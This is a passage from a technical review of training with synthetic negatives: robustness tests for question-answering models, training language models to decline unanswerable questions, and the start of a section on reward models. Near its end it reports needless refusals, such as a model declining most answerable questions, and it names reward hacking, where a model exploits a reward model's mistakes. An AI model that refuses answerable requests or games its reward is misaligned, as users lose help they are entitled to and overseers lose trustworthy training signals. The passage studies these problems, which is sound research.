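They treat the last term as a constant. What remains is the usual objective minus a penalty for being able to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. To estimate the penalty, they pair the hypothesis with random premises P′ from other examples. If α is the share of random premises, the part of the model that encodes the hypothesis learns to maximise

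(1 − α) ln p(y | P, H) − α ln p(y | P′, H).

A classifier is trained to predict the original label from the random pair. Training reverses the classifier's gradient before it reaches the hypothesis encoder, so the encoder learns to leave out information that helps the classifier predict the label.

Belinkov and colleagues trained models on SNLI and tested them on 12 other sets. Training with random premises improved accuracy on five of them, by as much as 31 points, but lowered accuracy on SNLI by 11 points on average and by nearly 50 in one case. In an artificial test, training failed when too many premises were random. For natural language inference, it was safer to remove the premise than to replace it. A related version did this by estimating the penalty with a classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It improved accuracy on nine of the 12 sets, mostly by small amounts, and lowered accuracy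 on SNLI by about one point.

The methods use similar corrupted inputs but need different things to be true.

| Method | Label of the corrupted input | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic negatives with separate scoring | "Wrong" | The corruption has destroyed the support for the answer |
| Contrastive estimation | Worse than the intact example | Close alternatives exist, and the intact example is better |
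| Correction with a biased model | Original label | The corruption keeps the shortcut but removes what the task requires, and the data contain exceptions |
| Random premises with a reversed signal | Original label | The encoder can lose the shortcut without losing meaning that the task needs |

Methods that keep the original label avoid mislabelled negatives, but they can't create the exceptions that the bean data would lack if nobody had thought of the lamp. Synthetic negatives can add such exceptions, and a biased model could then set their weights. At the 2020 rates, a biased model that sees only the question and option would give the intact cupboard triple a weight of 1/13 and the copy with a corrupted context a weight of 12/13. These weights balance the pair without three copies of everything. None of these papers tries this combination, which would give the same extra weight to any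 copy whose label is false.

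## What happens to robustness and to ordinary accuracy

The method of Shah and colleagues scores each option separately and adds negatives. They also trained a RoBERTa model with separate scoring alone, so we can see roughly how much each change contributes. The table gives percentage accuracy on the tests described earlier.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered | Wrong option replaced by the question | No options | No question | No context |
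|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARISTO, ordinary | 78.3 | 25.4 | 46.8 | 55.3 | 63.8 |
| ARISTO, separate scoring only | 75.5 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 51.8 | 61.3 |
| ARISTO, with negatives too | 75.8 | 55.5 | 26.9 | 35.4 | 42.4 |
| RACE, ordinary | 84.8 | 45.8 | not possible | 62.8 | 49.1 |
| RACE, separate scoring only | 83.9 | 75.1 | not possible | 60.0 | 49.4 |
| RACE, with negatives too | 83.9 | 72.4 | not possible | 12.4 | 20.6 |
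| QASC, ordinary | 85.2 | 7.9 | 50.2 | 34.3 | 55.8 |
| QASC, separate scoring only | 84.1 | 11.1 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 54.6 |
| QASC, with negatives too | 82.6 | 38.0 | 13.7 | 12.3 | 34.7 |

Random guessing scores 12.5% on QASC and about 25% on the other two. In the columns with a missing input, separate scoring alone changes each score by at most about seven points, and adding negatives then lowers the scores by 13 to 48 points.

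### What each change contributes

The replaced-option test is the most informative, because the program never puts a repeated question into the training data. Accuracy on it rose by 27 to 30 points on every dataset, but the loss and the negatives contributed different shares of the gain. On RACE, the loss alone raised accuracy from 45.8% to 75.1%, and adding negatives lowered it slightly, to 72.4%. On QASC, the loss added only 3 points and the negatives added 27. On ARISTO, the loss added 16 points and the negatives 14.

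One likely reason for the difference is that all four options of a RACE question share a passage. Suppose a model adds 5 to the score of any triple whose context repeats words from the question. On an ordinary RACE question, all four triples get the same bonus, so softmax cancels it and training never corrects it. In the test, only the altered option has ten copies of the question as its context, so it may be the only one to get the full bonus. Scoring each triple separately corrects this, because the bonus would push wrong triples towards "right".

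On QASC, each option has its own context, and the right option's context probably shares more words with the question. A bonus for this overlap would then help the model under either loss. Only the negatives penalize it, because some of them pair the overlapping context with a wrong option. ARISTO fits this explanation less well, because its options also have separate contexts but the loss still helped a good deal.

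Even with both changes, the QASC model is far from robust. Its accuracy falls from 82.6% to 38.0% when a copy of the question replaces one wrong option, so the model scores the copy above the right option on more than half of the questions it had answered correctly.

The division of credit between the negatives and separate scoring is approximate. Shah and colleagues did not train a model on the negatives with the old loss, which can't handle a question with no right option. They also trained the full method for a fifth epoch and don't make clear whether the model with separate scoring alone got one.

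### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Ordinary accuracy fell by 2.5 points on ARISTO, 0.9 on RACE and 2.6 on QASC. On ARISTO, separate scoring lowered accuracy by 2.8 points and the synthetic negatives raised it by 0.3. On RACE, separate scoring accounts for the whole fall. The negatives lowered accuracy only on QASC, by 1.5 points on top of the 1.1 lost to separate scoring.

These differences are small. Shah and colleagues tested on the development questions. Khot and colleagues provide 926 of these for QASC, so 1.1 points is about 10 questions and 1.5 points is about 14. If two equally good models disagreed on 100 of the questions, there would be a more than one-in-three chance that one would beat the other by at least 10.

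Accuracy also varies between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on a set of paraphrases. The error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points for the smaller model and 2.24 points for the larger. Shah and colleagues used the large version of RoBERTa and reported one score for each model and test, so this variation could account for much of the fall on any one dataset.

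A later comparison of the two losses casts more doubt on whether separate scoring lowers accuracy. In *Two is Better than Many?*, Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2022) trained the large RoBERTa with each loss and averaged five runs. On QASC with retrieved facts, separate scoring raised accuracy from 77.2% to 80.4%, the opposite of the 2020 result. The 2020 model had already been fine-tuned on RACE with the ordinary loss, which may explain both its higher starting accuracy and why separate scoring affected it differently.

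Separate scoring improved RoBERTa's accuracy on eight of the twelve tasks that Ghosal and colleagues tried. Accuracy fell most, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, on the two datasets whose right and wrong options share most of their words. In an example from one of these datasets, both options describe separating an egg by pressing a water bottle against the yolk, and they differ mainly in whether you then release the bottle or keep pushing. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that softmax is better at capturing such differences because it compares the options directly.

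Adding negatives does not have to lower ordinary accuracy. Elazar and colleagues trained T5-large, a language model, on MultiNLI with extra pairs in which a random first sentence replaced the original, all labelled "neutral". Its ordinary accuracy was 89.3% with or without the extra pairs, while the share of predictions that changed after such a swap rose from 71.5% to 99.7%. They kept every original example in the training data, whereas the 2020 program overwrites some of the correct triples.

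The same idea worked less well in a prompt. When Elazar and colleagues added swapped pairs to GPT-3's worked examples, the share of changed predictions rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%. Some loss of ordinary accuracy is also common with other kinds of altered text. According to *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), retraining reading models on naturally altered passages made them more robust to such alterations but lowered accuracy on clean text by varying amounts.

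### Why low scores on blanked inputs prove little

The tests with missing inputs show the largest changes, but they are weak evidence because the program used the same blank marker in training. A model could learn to give a very low score to any triple with a blank input and to score all other triples from the question and option alone. When every context is blank, this model would give all the options the same low score and could only guess, so it would pass the test perfectly even though it never reads the context on ordinary questions.

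A model may do badly on blanks before retraining because they are unfamiliar, as Elazar and colleagues point out, and after retraining because it has learned to reject them. A drop in its score on blanks therefore doesn't measure how much more of its input the model reads.

The scores without options look like a response to the marker. The ordinary QASC model scored 50.2%, probably helped by clues to the options in the retrieved contexts. The retrained model scored 13.7%, about the guess rate, even though those clues were still there. That satisfies the sanity expectation, but a model that rejected every triple containing a marker would get the same score.

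High scores on these tests can mislead too. Without contexts, the retrained model still got 34.7% on QASC and 42.4% on ARISTO, well above guessing. These scores don't necessarily show that it fails the reading expectation, because the model has to choose an option even if it gives all of them a low probability. With the bean context missing, a model might give the cupboard a 3% chance of being right and the other places 1% each. Those low probabilities are appropriate because nothing supports any of the places, but the test still counts the cupboard as a correct answer.

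Ghosal and colleagues' results suggest that a model that scores each option separately often ranks the right option first while rejecting every option. Without retrieved facts, their best model chose the right option on about 75% of QASC questions but gave it a probability above one half on only 55%, so this happened on about a fifth of the questions. A better test for such a model is to compare how often it accepts any option with and without the context. Shah and colleagues don't report this comparison.

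### A score below the guess rate

On RACE, the retrained model scored 12.4% without the question, about half the 25% expected from guessing. The development set from Lai and colleagues has 4,887 questions, so random guessing would nearly always score between 23% and 27%. The much lower score means that the model still gets information about the right option from the passage and options, but uses it in reverse. Someone who ruled out the model's choice and picked at random from the other three would be right 29% of the time.

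A model that had stopped relying on the passage and option alone would score about 25% on this test. Shah and colleagues instead treat lower scores as better, which would make 12.4% a better result than 25%.

This reversal could come from the appendix version of the program, which blanks the question only for right options. Suppose that when the question is present, the model scores the right option 3 and each wrong option −3. It can learn to reject the blanked examples in at least two ways.

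| What the model learns to do when the question is blank | Right option | Each wrong option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract 8 from every option | −5 | −11 | Right option still ranks first |
| Subtract 8 only from options that look right | −5 | −3 | Right option ranks last |

Both give the same training loss, because the training data never contain a wrong option with a blank question. If the program blanked the question for all four options, as the paper's main text describes, each wrong option in the second row would have about seven times the loss of the right one. Training would then lower the wrong options' scores more strongly and reduce the reversal.

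This explanation is only an inference, and it requires the same program to have led to different behavior on QASC and ARISTO, where the model did not score clearly below the guess rate. The RACE model also scored slightly below the guess rate without the passage, at 20.6%, even though the program blanks the contexts of wrong options too.

Research on answering questions about pictures gives a clearer example of information used in reverse. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) examines VQA-CP, a dataset designed so that answers common in training are rare in the test. If "yes" is the usual answer to one type of question in training, "no" is the usual answer in the test. A program that did not use the pictures and favoured the answers that were rarer in training got 83% of the yes/no questions right, more than any of the published methods in the comparison.

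The same paper tests a method similar to swapped-context negatives, which pairs each question with a random picture and trains the model to lower the score of the original answer. With a heavy weight on these pairs, accuracy on the rearranged test rose from 38.8% to 55.4%, but accuracy on held-out questions from the training source fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Much of the apparent gain came from yes/no questions, where a model can score well on the rearranged test by reversing the usual answer.

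Earlier studies mostly missed such losses because they measured ordinary accuracy after retraining the model on a more balanced dataset. With that retraining, the same method lowered accuracy only from 59.9% to 57.2%. Giving the method less weight did slightly improve accuracy on questions that are harder to answer using shortcuts, from 44.0% to 46.0%, but lowered it by about two points on ordinary questions of the same kind.

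### Results for crossover and mutation

Huang and colleagues tested their two operations on BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa with four datasets. In ROC, the model chooses the right ending to a story, in COPA a cause or effect, in ARCT the assumption that connects a reason to a claim, and in ReClor the answer to a question about the logic of a passage. Each method doubled the training data, and back-translation served as a comparison. The stress tests replace the wrong choice, using ten operations such as adding a negation, changing a name or replacing a word with a synonym. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

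| Dataset and test | No added data | Back-translation | Crossover | Mutation | Both operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROC, ordinary | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.2 | 89.8 | 89.6 |
| ROC, stress | 81.2 | 81.2 | 86.5 | 88.6 | 91.4 |
| COPA, ordinary | 66.6 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 68.4 | 71.2 |
| COPA, stress | 63.3 | 70.1 | 79.2 | 78.1 | 83.1 |
| ARCT, ordinary | 72.7 | 76.3 | 73.8 | 73.0 | 73.2 |
| ARCT, stress | 62.0 | 62.3 | 68.8 | 73.1 | 77.3 |
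| ReClor, ordinary | 50.9 | 52.2 | 50.6 | 50.8 | 48.7 |
| ReClor, stress | 36.8 | 39.8 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 56.1 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the operations maintain or improve ordinary accuracy. The clearest improvement is on COPA, where crossover raised BERT from 62.0% to 72.8%. But COPA has only 500 training questions, and back-translation raised BERT to 68.6%, so part of the gain probably comes from more data of any kind. On ReClor, which has 4,638 training questions, using both operations lowered the accuracy of all three models. Training with both also lowered RoBERTa's ordinary accuracy by 0.9 to 3.8 points across all four datasets.

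The stress scores rose by 10 to 20 points with both crossover and mutation, but these operations also produced 33% to 37% of the stress questions, so the models had practised on the same alterations.

Another 32% to 46% of the stress questions, depending on the dataset, also resemble the training data because the wrong choice is an edited copy of the right one. One example changes "They called the police" to "They didn't called the police". Mutation trains a model to prefer a sentence to a scrambled copy of it, so the model may reject the edited copy for its grammar without using the premise.

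A better test is whether training on one operation helps with the other. Over the twelve combinations of model and dataset, the average score on the crossover test was 71% with no added data, 74% with back-translation, 76% with mutation and 97% with crossover. Mutation therefore did little more for this test than paraphrasing did, although it raised the stress scores considerably. (Each model took the crossover test only on questions it had already answered correctly, so the sets of questions differ a little.)

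### How to run a fair check

A developer can avoid most of these problems by using the following procedure to test whether synthetic negatives have made a model read its inputs.

1. Before training, choose several alterations to keep out of the training data. If the negatives use blanks and random swaps, the tests could include the repeated question and contexts that make an unusual answer right, such as a lamp-lit cupboard. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), which builds its tests on RACE, argues for using several kinds of alteration, because a robust model should cope with more than one. The developer should also read a sample of the altered questions. Elazar and colleagues checked 50 swapped pairs from each dataset and dropped SNLI, where the new label was right only 70% of the time.

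2. Work out the guess rate for each test with a missing input, and treat scores well below it as a fault. If the model scores options separately, also count how often it accepts any of them. For models that reason in writing, Balepur and colleagues recommend reading the reasoning as well, since accuracy without an input doesn't reveal whether the model used a poor clue or a sensible inference.

3. Train four versions of the model: one with ordinary training, one with only the new loss, one with only the negatives, and one with both. The version with only negatives can keep softmax if the intact right triple stays in the question and its corrupted copies become extra wrong options. All four should train for the same number of steps, so that a longer run doesn't get credit that belongs to the negatives.

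4. Repeat each version with several random seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MultiNLI. Ordinary accuracy always fell between 83.6% and 84.8%, but on sentences with the subject and object exchanged, it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. With five runs per version and a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If the standard deviation is 2.24, the standard error is 1.4, and a fall of one point could easily be luck. Five runs of all four versions would take at least 67 hours on ARISTO with the 2020 hardware, and 400 on RACE.

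5. If possible, start from more than one pretrained model. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, pretrained 278 small networks on the same statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each network on a new task. Accuracy on combinations of cities unlike those in the fine-tuning data ranged from 7% to 50%, and for most networks the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed. These are toy networks, but repeated fine-tuning of a single RoBERTa would miss any variation of this kind.

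6. Measure ordinary accuracy and robustness on the same trained models, and choose the settings on different questions from the ones used for the final scores. Otherwise the developer may pick whichever setting happens to suit the robustness test, as many of the studies using VQA-CP did.

7. Repeat the comparison on a second dataset with a different structure. Someone who had tested only RACE would have concluded that the negatives did nothing for the repeated-question test, and someone who had tested only QASC would have given them nearly all the credit.

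## Language models that answer from supplied documents

A language model that writes its own answer can decline to answer, for example by replying "I don't know", whereas a multiple-choice model has to pick an option even when its context is blank. A synthetic negative can therefore pair a question with an altered context and make the refusal the correct response. Suppose the question asks which of a class's bean plants is the palest, and the passage lists the four places where the plants were kept but omits the sentence about light. A system that must answer only from its documents should decline, although a model drawing on general knowledge of plants would guess the one in the cupboard.

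Many of these systems use retrieval, in which a search engine finds passages for each question and the model answers from them. A search nearly always returns something, so the model rarely receives an empty context. The usual problem is that the passages are on the right subject but don't contain the answer.

Like the SQuAD models trained on negative examples, a language model that learns to decline unanswerable questions may also refuse questions that the passage does answer. A study therefore has to report these mistaken refusals as well as the unanswerable questions that the model tries to answer.

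Some tests make unanswerable items too easy to spot. According to *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), participants in MTRAG, a benchmark of conversations about documents, found that all its unanswerable items for answer-writing came with empty passages. The paper also describes a labelling error that appears as search engines improve. For one task marked unanswerable, 27 systems retrieved relevant passages, and a system that answers correctly from such a passage may be scored as wrong.

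### How often models decline

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. One dataset was SQuAD 2.0. The researchers made three others by taking maths and science problems with introductory text and deleting everything before the final question.

The models declined almost every time on one set of questions with no known answer, and almost never on a set of medical questions. Size made little difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning declined 24% less often on average than the versions without it. They often invented the missing information, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. (Another language model judged which responses counted as refusals, and it was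 right on 88% of a hand-checked sample, so small differences between models mean little.)

Those models date from 2025 or earlier. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models, most of them newer, on unaltered documents. The models received pages from a March 2025 snapshot of a wiki about the game Minecraft. Of the 1,000 questions, 300 were about things the wiki documented only later. One question was how much protection copper horse armour gives, but the available pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour.

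One model replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and would give no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as an error because the model had no basis for claiming that the item didn't exist. They accept only responses that state the information is missing. Models in this test may also use what they learned in training, so they should decline only when neither the documents nor that training supports an answer.

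The table gives averages over 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In the last row, the model could ask for up to two more searches.

| Documents supplied | Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Answerable questions attempted | Score for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 90.6% | 24.3% |
| Five passages | 56.4% | 97.3% | 68.5% |
| Five passages, then further searches | 46.4% | 97.9% | 69.3% |

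Further searching improved accuracy only slightly but made the models answer more of the questions they should have declined. In a comparison of 11 models, retrieving ten passages instead of five lowered the rate of correct refusals from 56.8% to 51.7%. More text on the right subject seems to make a missing fact harder to notice, which is a reason to train on passages that are on topic but lack the answer.

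Neither a model's size nor its release date was significantly associated with correct refusals. Turning on reasoning lowered correct refusals by 14 percentage points on average when models had no documents, but by only 0.9 points when they had five passages, with large differences between models.

### Keeping or removing the passage

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, compared negatives that keep their passage with negatives that do not. They trained a small classifier and kept the language model's weights fixed.

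The classifier predicts whether the passage contains the answer. Its input is the language model's internal state at one layer, taken at the end of the prompt, before the model starts to write. This state is a long list of numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score.

Zhang and colleagues trained two versions of a classifier on the same questions, labels and positive examples. In one unanswerable example, the first version trained on a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc, and the second trained on the same question with the passage field left blank.

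A classifier trained on blanks might rank questions well but put its cut-off between "answerable" and "unanswerable" in the wrong place. The researchers therefore calibrated both versions by fitting a curve that turns each score into a probability, using the same labelled examples for both, all with their real passages. If a bad cut-off were the only fault of training on blanks, calibration would fix it.

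They measured the probabilities with the Brier loss:

Brier loss = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the predicted probability that passage i contains the answer, and yᵢ is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect predictions give 0, and a constant prediction of 50% gives 0.25.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, with ties counting half. Suppose two answerable questions score 3 and 1, and two unanswerable ones score 2 and 0. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. No cut-off separates the two groups perfectly. Recalibrating the scores with a strictly increasing function would not change this, because the questions would stay in the same order.

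The tests used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it. The SQuAD 2.0 test had 1,312 questions, half of them unanswerable, from articles that the classifiers had not trained on. The RepLiQA test had 1,280 questions, 260 of them unanswerable, about fictional documents.

| Dataset and model | Brier loss, passages kept | Brier loss, passages removed | AUROC, passages kept | AUROC, passages removed |
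|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.934 | 0.904 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.992 | 0.978 |

Keeping the passages gave better probabilities and better ranking in all four comparisons, so calibration had not made up for training on blanks.

Testing only with blank passages would have hidden how much worse the study's blank-trained classifiers did with real ones. On the SQuAD training articles, these classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 when the unanswerable test questions also had blank passages. With real passages, their AUROC ranged from 0.534, barely above chance, to 0.924, depending on the model and layer.

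### From better predictions to better answers

Zhang and colleagues then used the classifiers to filter answers. Each language model wrote one response to each of 11,873 SQuAD 2.0 questions, and the classifier either kept it or replaced it with a refusal. Refusing an unanswerable question earns full F1 credit. They chose each cut-off to maximise F1 on 128 other responses.

| Model and filter | F1 | Exactly correct answers blocked | Answers to unanswerable questions blocked |
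|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, no filter | 81.51 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen, passages removed in training | 78.71 | 1,060 | 864 |
| Qwen, passages kept in training | 82.70 | 558 | 762 |
| Gemma, no filter | 70.65 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma, passages removed in training | 76.92 | 587 | 1,450 |
| Gemma, passages kept in training | 78.85 | 157 | 1,159 |

Keeping the passages in training raised F1 by 3.99 points for Qwen and 1.93 for Gemma because the filter blocked fewer correct answers. However, the filter also let through more answers to unanswerable questions, 102 more for Qwen and 291 more for Gemma.

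Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an unsupported answer does compared with losing a correct one. For Qwen, the filter saved 502 correct answers in exchange for the 102 unsupported ones. At these cut-offs, training on blanks would be preferable only if an unsupported answer did about five times as much harm. For Gemma, it would need to do only about 1.5 times as much. A developer could also move the cut-off. When Zhang and colleagues chose stricter cut-offs, letting through at most 5% or 10% of the answers to unanswerable calibration questions, keeping the passages still gave the higher F1 for both models.

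Part of Qwen's gain arises because the filter used for comparison, which was trained on blanks, did worse than no filter. The better filter's 1.19-point lead over no filter could be due to chance. For Gemma, its 0.72-point lead over a simpler filter based on the probability the model assigns to the refusal could also be due to chance.

The researchers compared removing the passages with keeping them across 16 combinations of dataset, model, layer and type of classifier, each also using the probability of a refusal. Removing the passages gave the lower Brier loss in six combinations, by at most 0.004. Five of those six used a simpler classifier, which takes the difference between the average internal states for answerable and unanswerable questions. With the main type of classifier, keeping the passages gave the lower loss in seven of eight comparisons, by up to 0.022.

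The RepLiQA results are weaker evidence about reading because the labels are easy to predict from length. A classifier given only the number of words in the question and the passage averaged 95.3% accuracy over the answerable and unanswerable questions. The classifiers that used the models' internal states averaged 91.6% for Qwen and 86.8% for Gemma.

Keeping the passages also helped the word-count classifier, lowering its Brier loss from 0.099 to 0.041, even though word counts can't show whether a passage answers a question. The classifier probably improved because blank negatives all have a passage length of zero, so it can't learn from them how long real unanswerable passages are. The result on SQuAD 2.0 is more informative because word counts gave only 52.7% accuracy there. Even so, removing a passage changes its subject, its length and the presence of text together, and the experiment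 doesn't separate these effects.

### Models that detect the gap and answer anyway

These classifiers work because the language model's internal state already contains information about whether the passage answers the question, though the model's response may not reflect it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, compared the scores a model gave to the most likely first word of an answer and the most likely first word of a refusal. Across ten models and three datasets, including SQuAD 2.0, the answer word scored higher on 27% of unanswerable questions. The rate was 11% for one model and 41% for another.

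They then identified the parts of each model that most influence this choice and trained a small classifier on their activity, without changing the models themselves. The classifier's decisions were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own, with 2.5 times fewer needless refusals.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, found a similar gap in five reasoning models. The models declined to answer only 17% to 54% of maths problems that a program had made unanswerable, but they could often explain what was wrong with a problem when the researchers interrupted their reasoning to ask. The researchers then monitored the models' internal states for signs that they recognised the flaw, and steered them towards refusing when those signs appeared. This raised the refusal rate to between 61% and 78%, and changed accuracy on the answerable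 problems by between −2.5 and +0.7 points.

### Training on damaged maths problems

The damaged problems come from *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, in which Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained language models on them directly. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. If only correct answers earn a reward, a model can sometimes earn it by guessing but never by refusing. After ordinary training of this kind on maths problems, one Qwen model's refusal rate on unanswerable problems fell from 30% to 8%.

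Shi and colleagues had another language model, o3-mini, damage competition problems by deleting a condition, making it vague or contradicting it, or by removing the question. In one original problem, consecutive whole numbers starting at 1 are on a blackboard. Someone erases one number, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17, so the erased number must be 7. Without the condition that the numbers start at 1, they could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, so the problem no longer has a single answer. Given this version, a model with ordinary training assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

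Two of the researchers checked 300 of the altered problems and judged 87% of the changes correct. The rate was 67% when GPT-4o made the changes, mainly because many of its problems were still answerable or obviously broken.

They then replaced 10% of the training problems with damaged ones. The reward was 1 for a correct answer to an intact problem or "I don't know" to a damaged one, and 0 for anything else. The table compares this method with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its last column shows the average accuracy across five sets of answerable maths problems.

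| Model | Refusals, damaged problems | Refusals, unanswerable problems written by people | Refusals, unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, answerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 73% | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 2% → 90% | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 1% | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 49.4% → 47.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 75% | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 33.8% → 31.8% |

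The three larger models learned to refuse most unanswerable problems but lost two to four points of accuracy. The smallest model lost about as much accuracy and barely learned to refuse unanswerable maths problems. It began to refuse reliably only when 30% of its training problems were damaged.

Larger shares can cost more accuracy. Suppose a model can't tell damaged problems from intact ones, solves a fraction s of the intact ones, and trains on data in which a fraction u is damaged. Answering earns (1 − u)s on average and refusing earns u, so refusing pays better whenever

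s < u / (1 − u).

If the model cannot detect the damage and 10% of problems are damaged, refusing earns more reward than answering on any type of problem the model solves less than 11% of the time. That threshold rises to 43% when 30% of problems are damaged, and at 50% refusing earns more on every problem. In the experiment, raising the share of damaged problems from 0% to 50% lowered average accuracy from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

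Shi and colleagues take the rise in refusals on factual questions as evidence that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But the test's factual questions were all unanswerable, and its only answerable questions were about maths. A model that refused every question outside maths would get a perfect score on the factual questions, so the rise could also reflect a general habit of refusing unfamiliar questions.

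### Removing evidence from retrieved passages

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to documents. They run several search engines on each question and use the results as the context. For half of the training examples, they make sure that the supporting passages are present. For the other half, they replace those passages with distracting ones. They reject the simplest design, which pairs some questions with only their supporting passages and others with random irrelevant ones, because a model can tell the two groups apart by topic.

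The number of passages stays the same, so length is a weak clue to the label, and both halves contain related but unhelpful text. This avoids the main weaknesses of blanks and random swaps. Some negatives may still be mislabelled, as can happen when training search engines.

The reward has three parts. The model earns 0.5 for using the required format and another 1 for correctly judging whether the evidence is sufficient. If it correctly accepts the evidence, it also earns credit for quoting the right sentences and giving the right answer. When the evidence is missing, the model can still offer an answer from memory with a warning, but that answer earns no reward.

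Half the examples contain sufficient evidence and half do not, so a model that always calls the evidence insufficient earns an average of 1.0. A model that always accepts the evidence earns 1.0 plus half the average credit for quotations and answers. Judging every example correctly earns 1.5 plus the same half credit, so the model gains most by telling the two kinds of example apart. Zhao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 2,000 annotated questions and report higher overall accuracy than earlier methods on two datasets.

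### Rewarding refusals without any negatives

A model can also learn from ordinary problems when to decline to answer. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds no synthetic unanswerable problems to the training data. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, c for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, with c between 0 and 1. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the chance of being right is above c. Setting c to 0.8 treats the harm of a wrong answer, relative to refusing, as four times the benefit of a right one.

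Ordinary reinforcement learning often fails with this reward. Early in training, the model gets most hard problems wrong, so refusing brings more reward than answering. Once it refuses almost every time, it attempts too few problems to learn which ones it could solve. In one run with c = 0.4, the model ended up refusing everything.

Arora and colleagues instead maximise

(1 − c) ln P(correct) + c ln(1 − P(wrong)).

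The logarithm preserves the incentive to solve problems. If the chance of a correct answer falls from 2% to 1%, ln P(correct) falls by 0.69, the same as if it fell from 100% to 50%. With this objective and the same c, the model solved 21% of the training problems and refused 58%.

A single model was trained with several values of c, each with its own instruction in the prompt about how cautious to be. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the model gave wrong answers 79.1% of the time when instructed always to answer and 8.9% of the time under the most cautious instruction. Refusals rose by 73.3 points, nearly all in place of wrong answers, while correct answers fell by 3.1 points.

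Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model's F1 score, which penalises both missed and needless refusals, rose from 0.472 with a fairly optimistic instruction to 0.677 with the most cautious one. A standard model of the same size scored 0.590.

However, this reward does not teach a model to rely on its documents. The answer "the one in the cupboard" earns the full reward even if the bean context is missing, so a system that must answer only from the supplied text still needs synthetic negative examples.

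### The cost of needless refusals

A strict limit on unsupported answers can block many correct ones, even with a good classifier. In one setting, Zhang and colleagues chose a cut-off that let through at most 5% of Gemma's answers to unanswerable calibration questions. On the full test, which had 5,928 answerable questions, the filter blocked 3,078 exactly correct answers. F1 fell to 60.19, about ten points below Gemma's score with no filter.

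Training a language model to refuse can have the same effect. The Minecraft test included two versions of Trust-Align, which earlier researchers had trained to answer only from retrieved documents. The smaller version correctly declined 89.3% of the 300 unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it started from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the 700 answerable ones.

Trust-Align's stricter rule explains only a few of these refusals. The model declined 56% of the answerable questions, but the search engine failed to find the passage containing the answer for only 9% of them.

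In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to decline unanswerable questions and explain what information is missing, and they report that it still performed strongly on answerable ones. In the Minecraft test, Thakur and colleagues found that it declined more unanswerable questions than its starting model but also attempted fewer answerable ones. All three specially trained models came close to the best trade-offs other models had achieved, but none clearly improved on them.

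A model can decline most unanswerable questions without also declining many answerable ones. Gemma 4 31B, without special training of this kind, declined 83.3% of the unanswerable questions and attempted 95.7% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined slightly more of the unanswerable questions, 87.7%, but attempted only 78.7% of the answerable ones.

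## Reward models that ignore the prompt

Unlike maths problems, most requests have no answer that a program can check, so developers train a reward model to score responses. The language model may then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. Some of these mistakes arise because the training data let the reward model pick the preferred response without using the prompt.

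### Training on comparisons

Each training example has a prompt x, a chosen response y₊ and a rejected response y₋, which is the negative. The usual loss is

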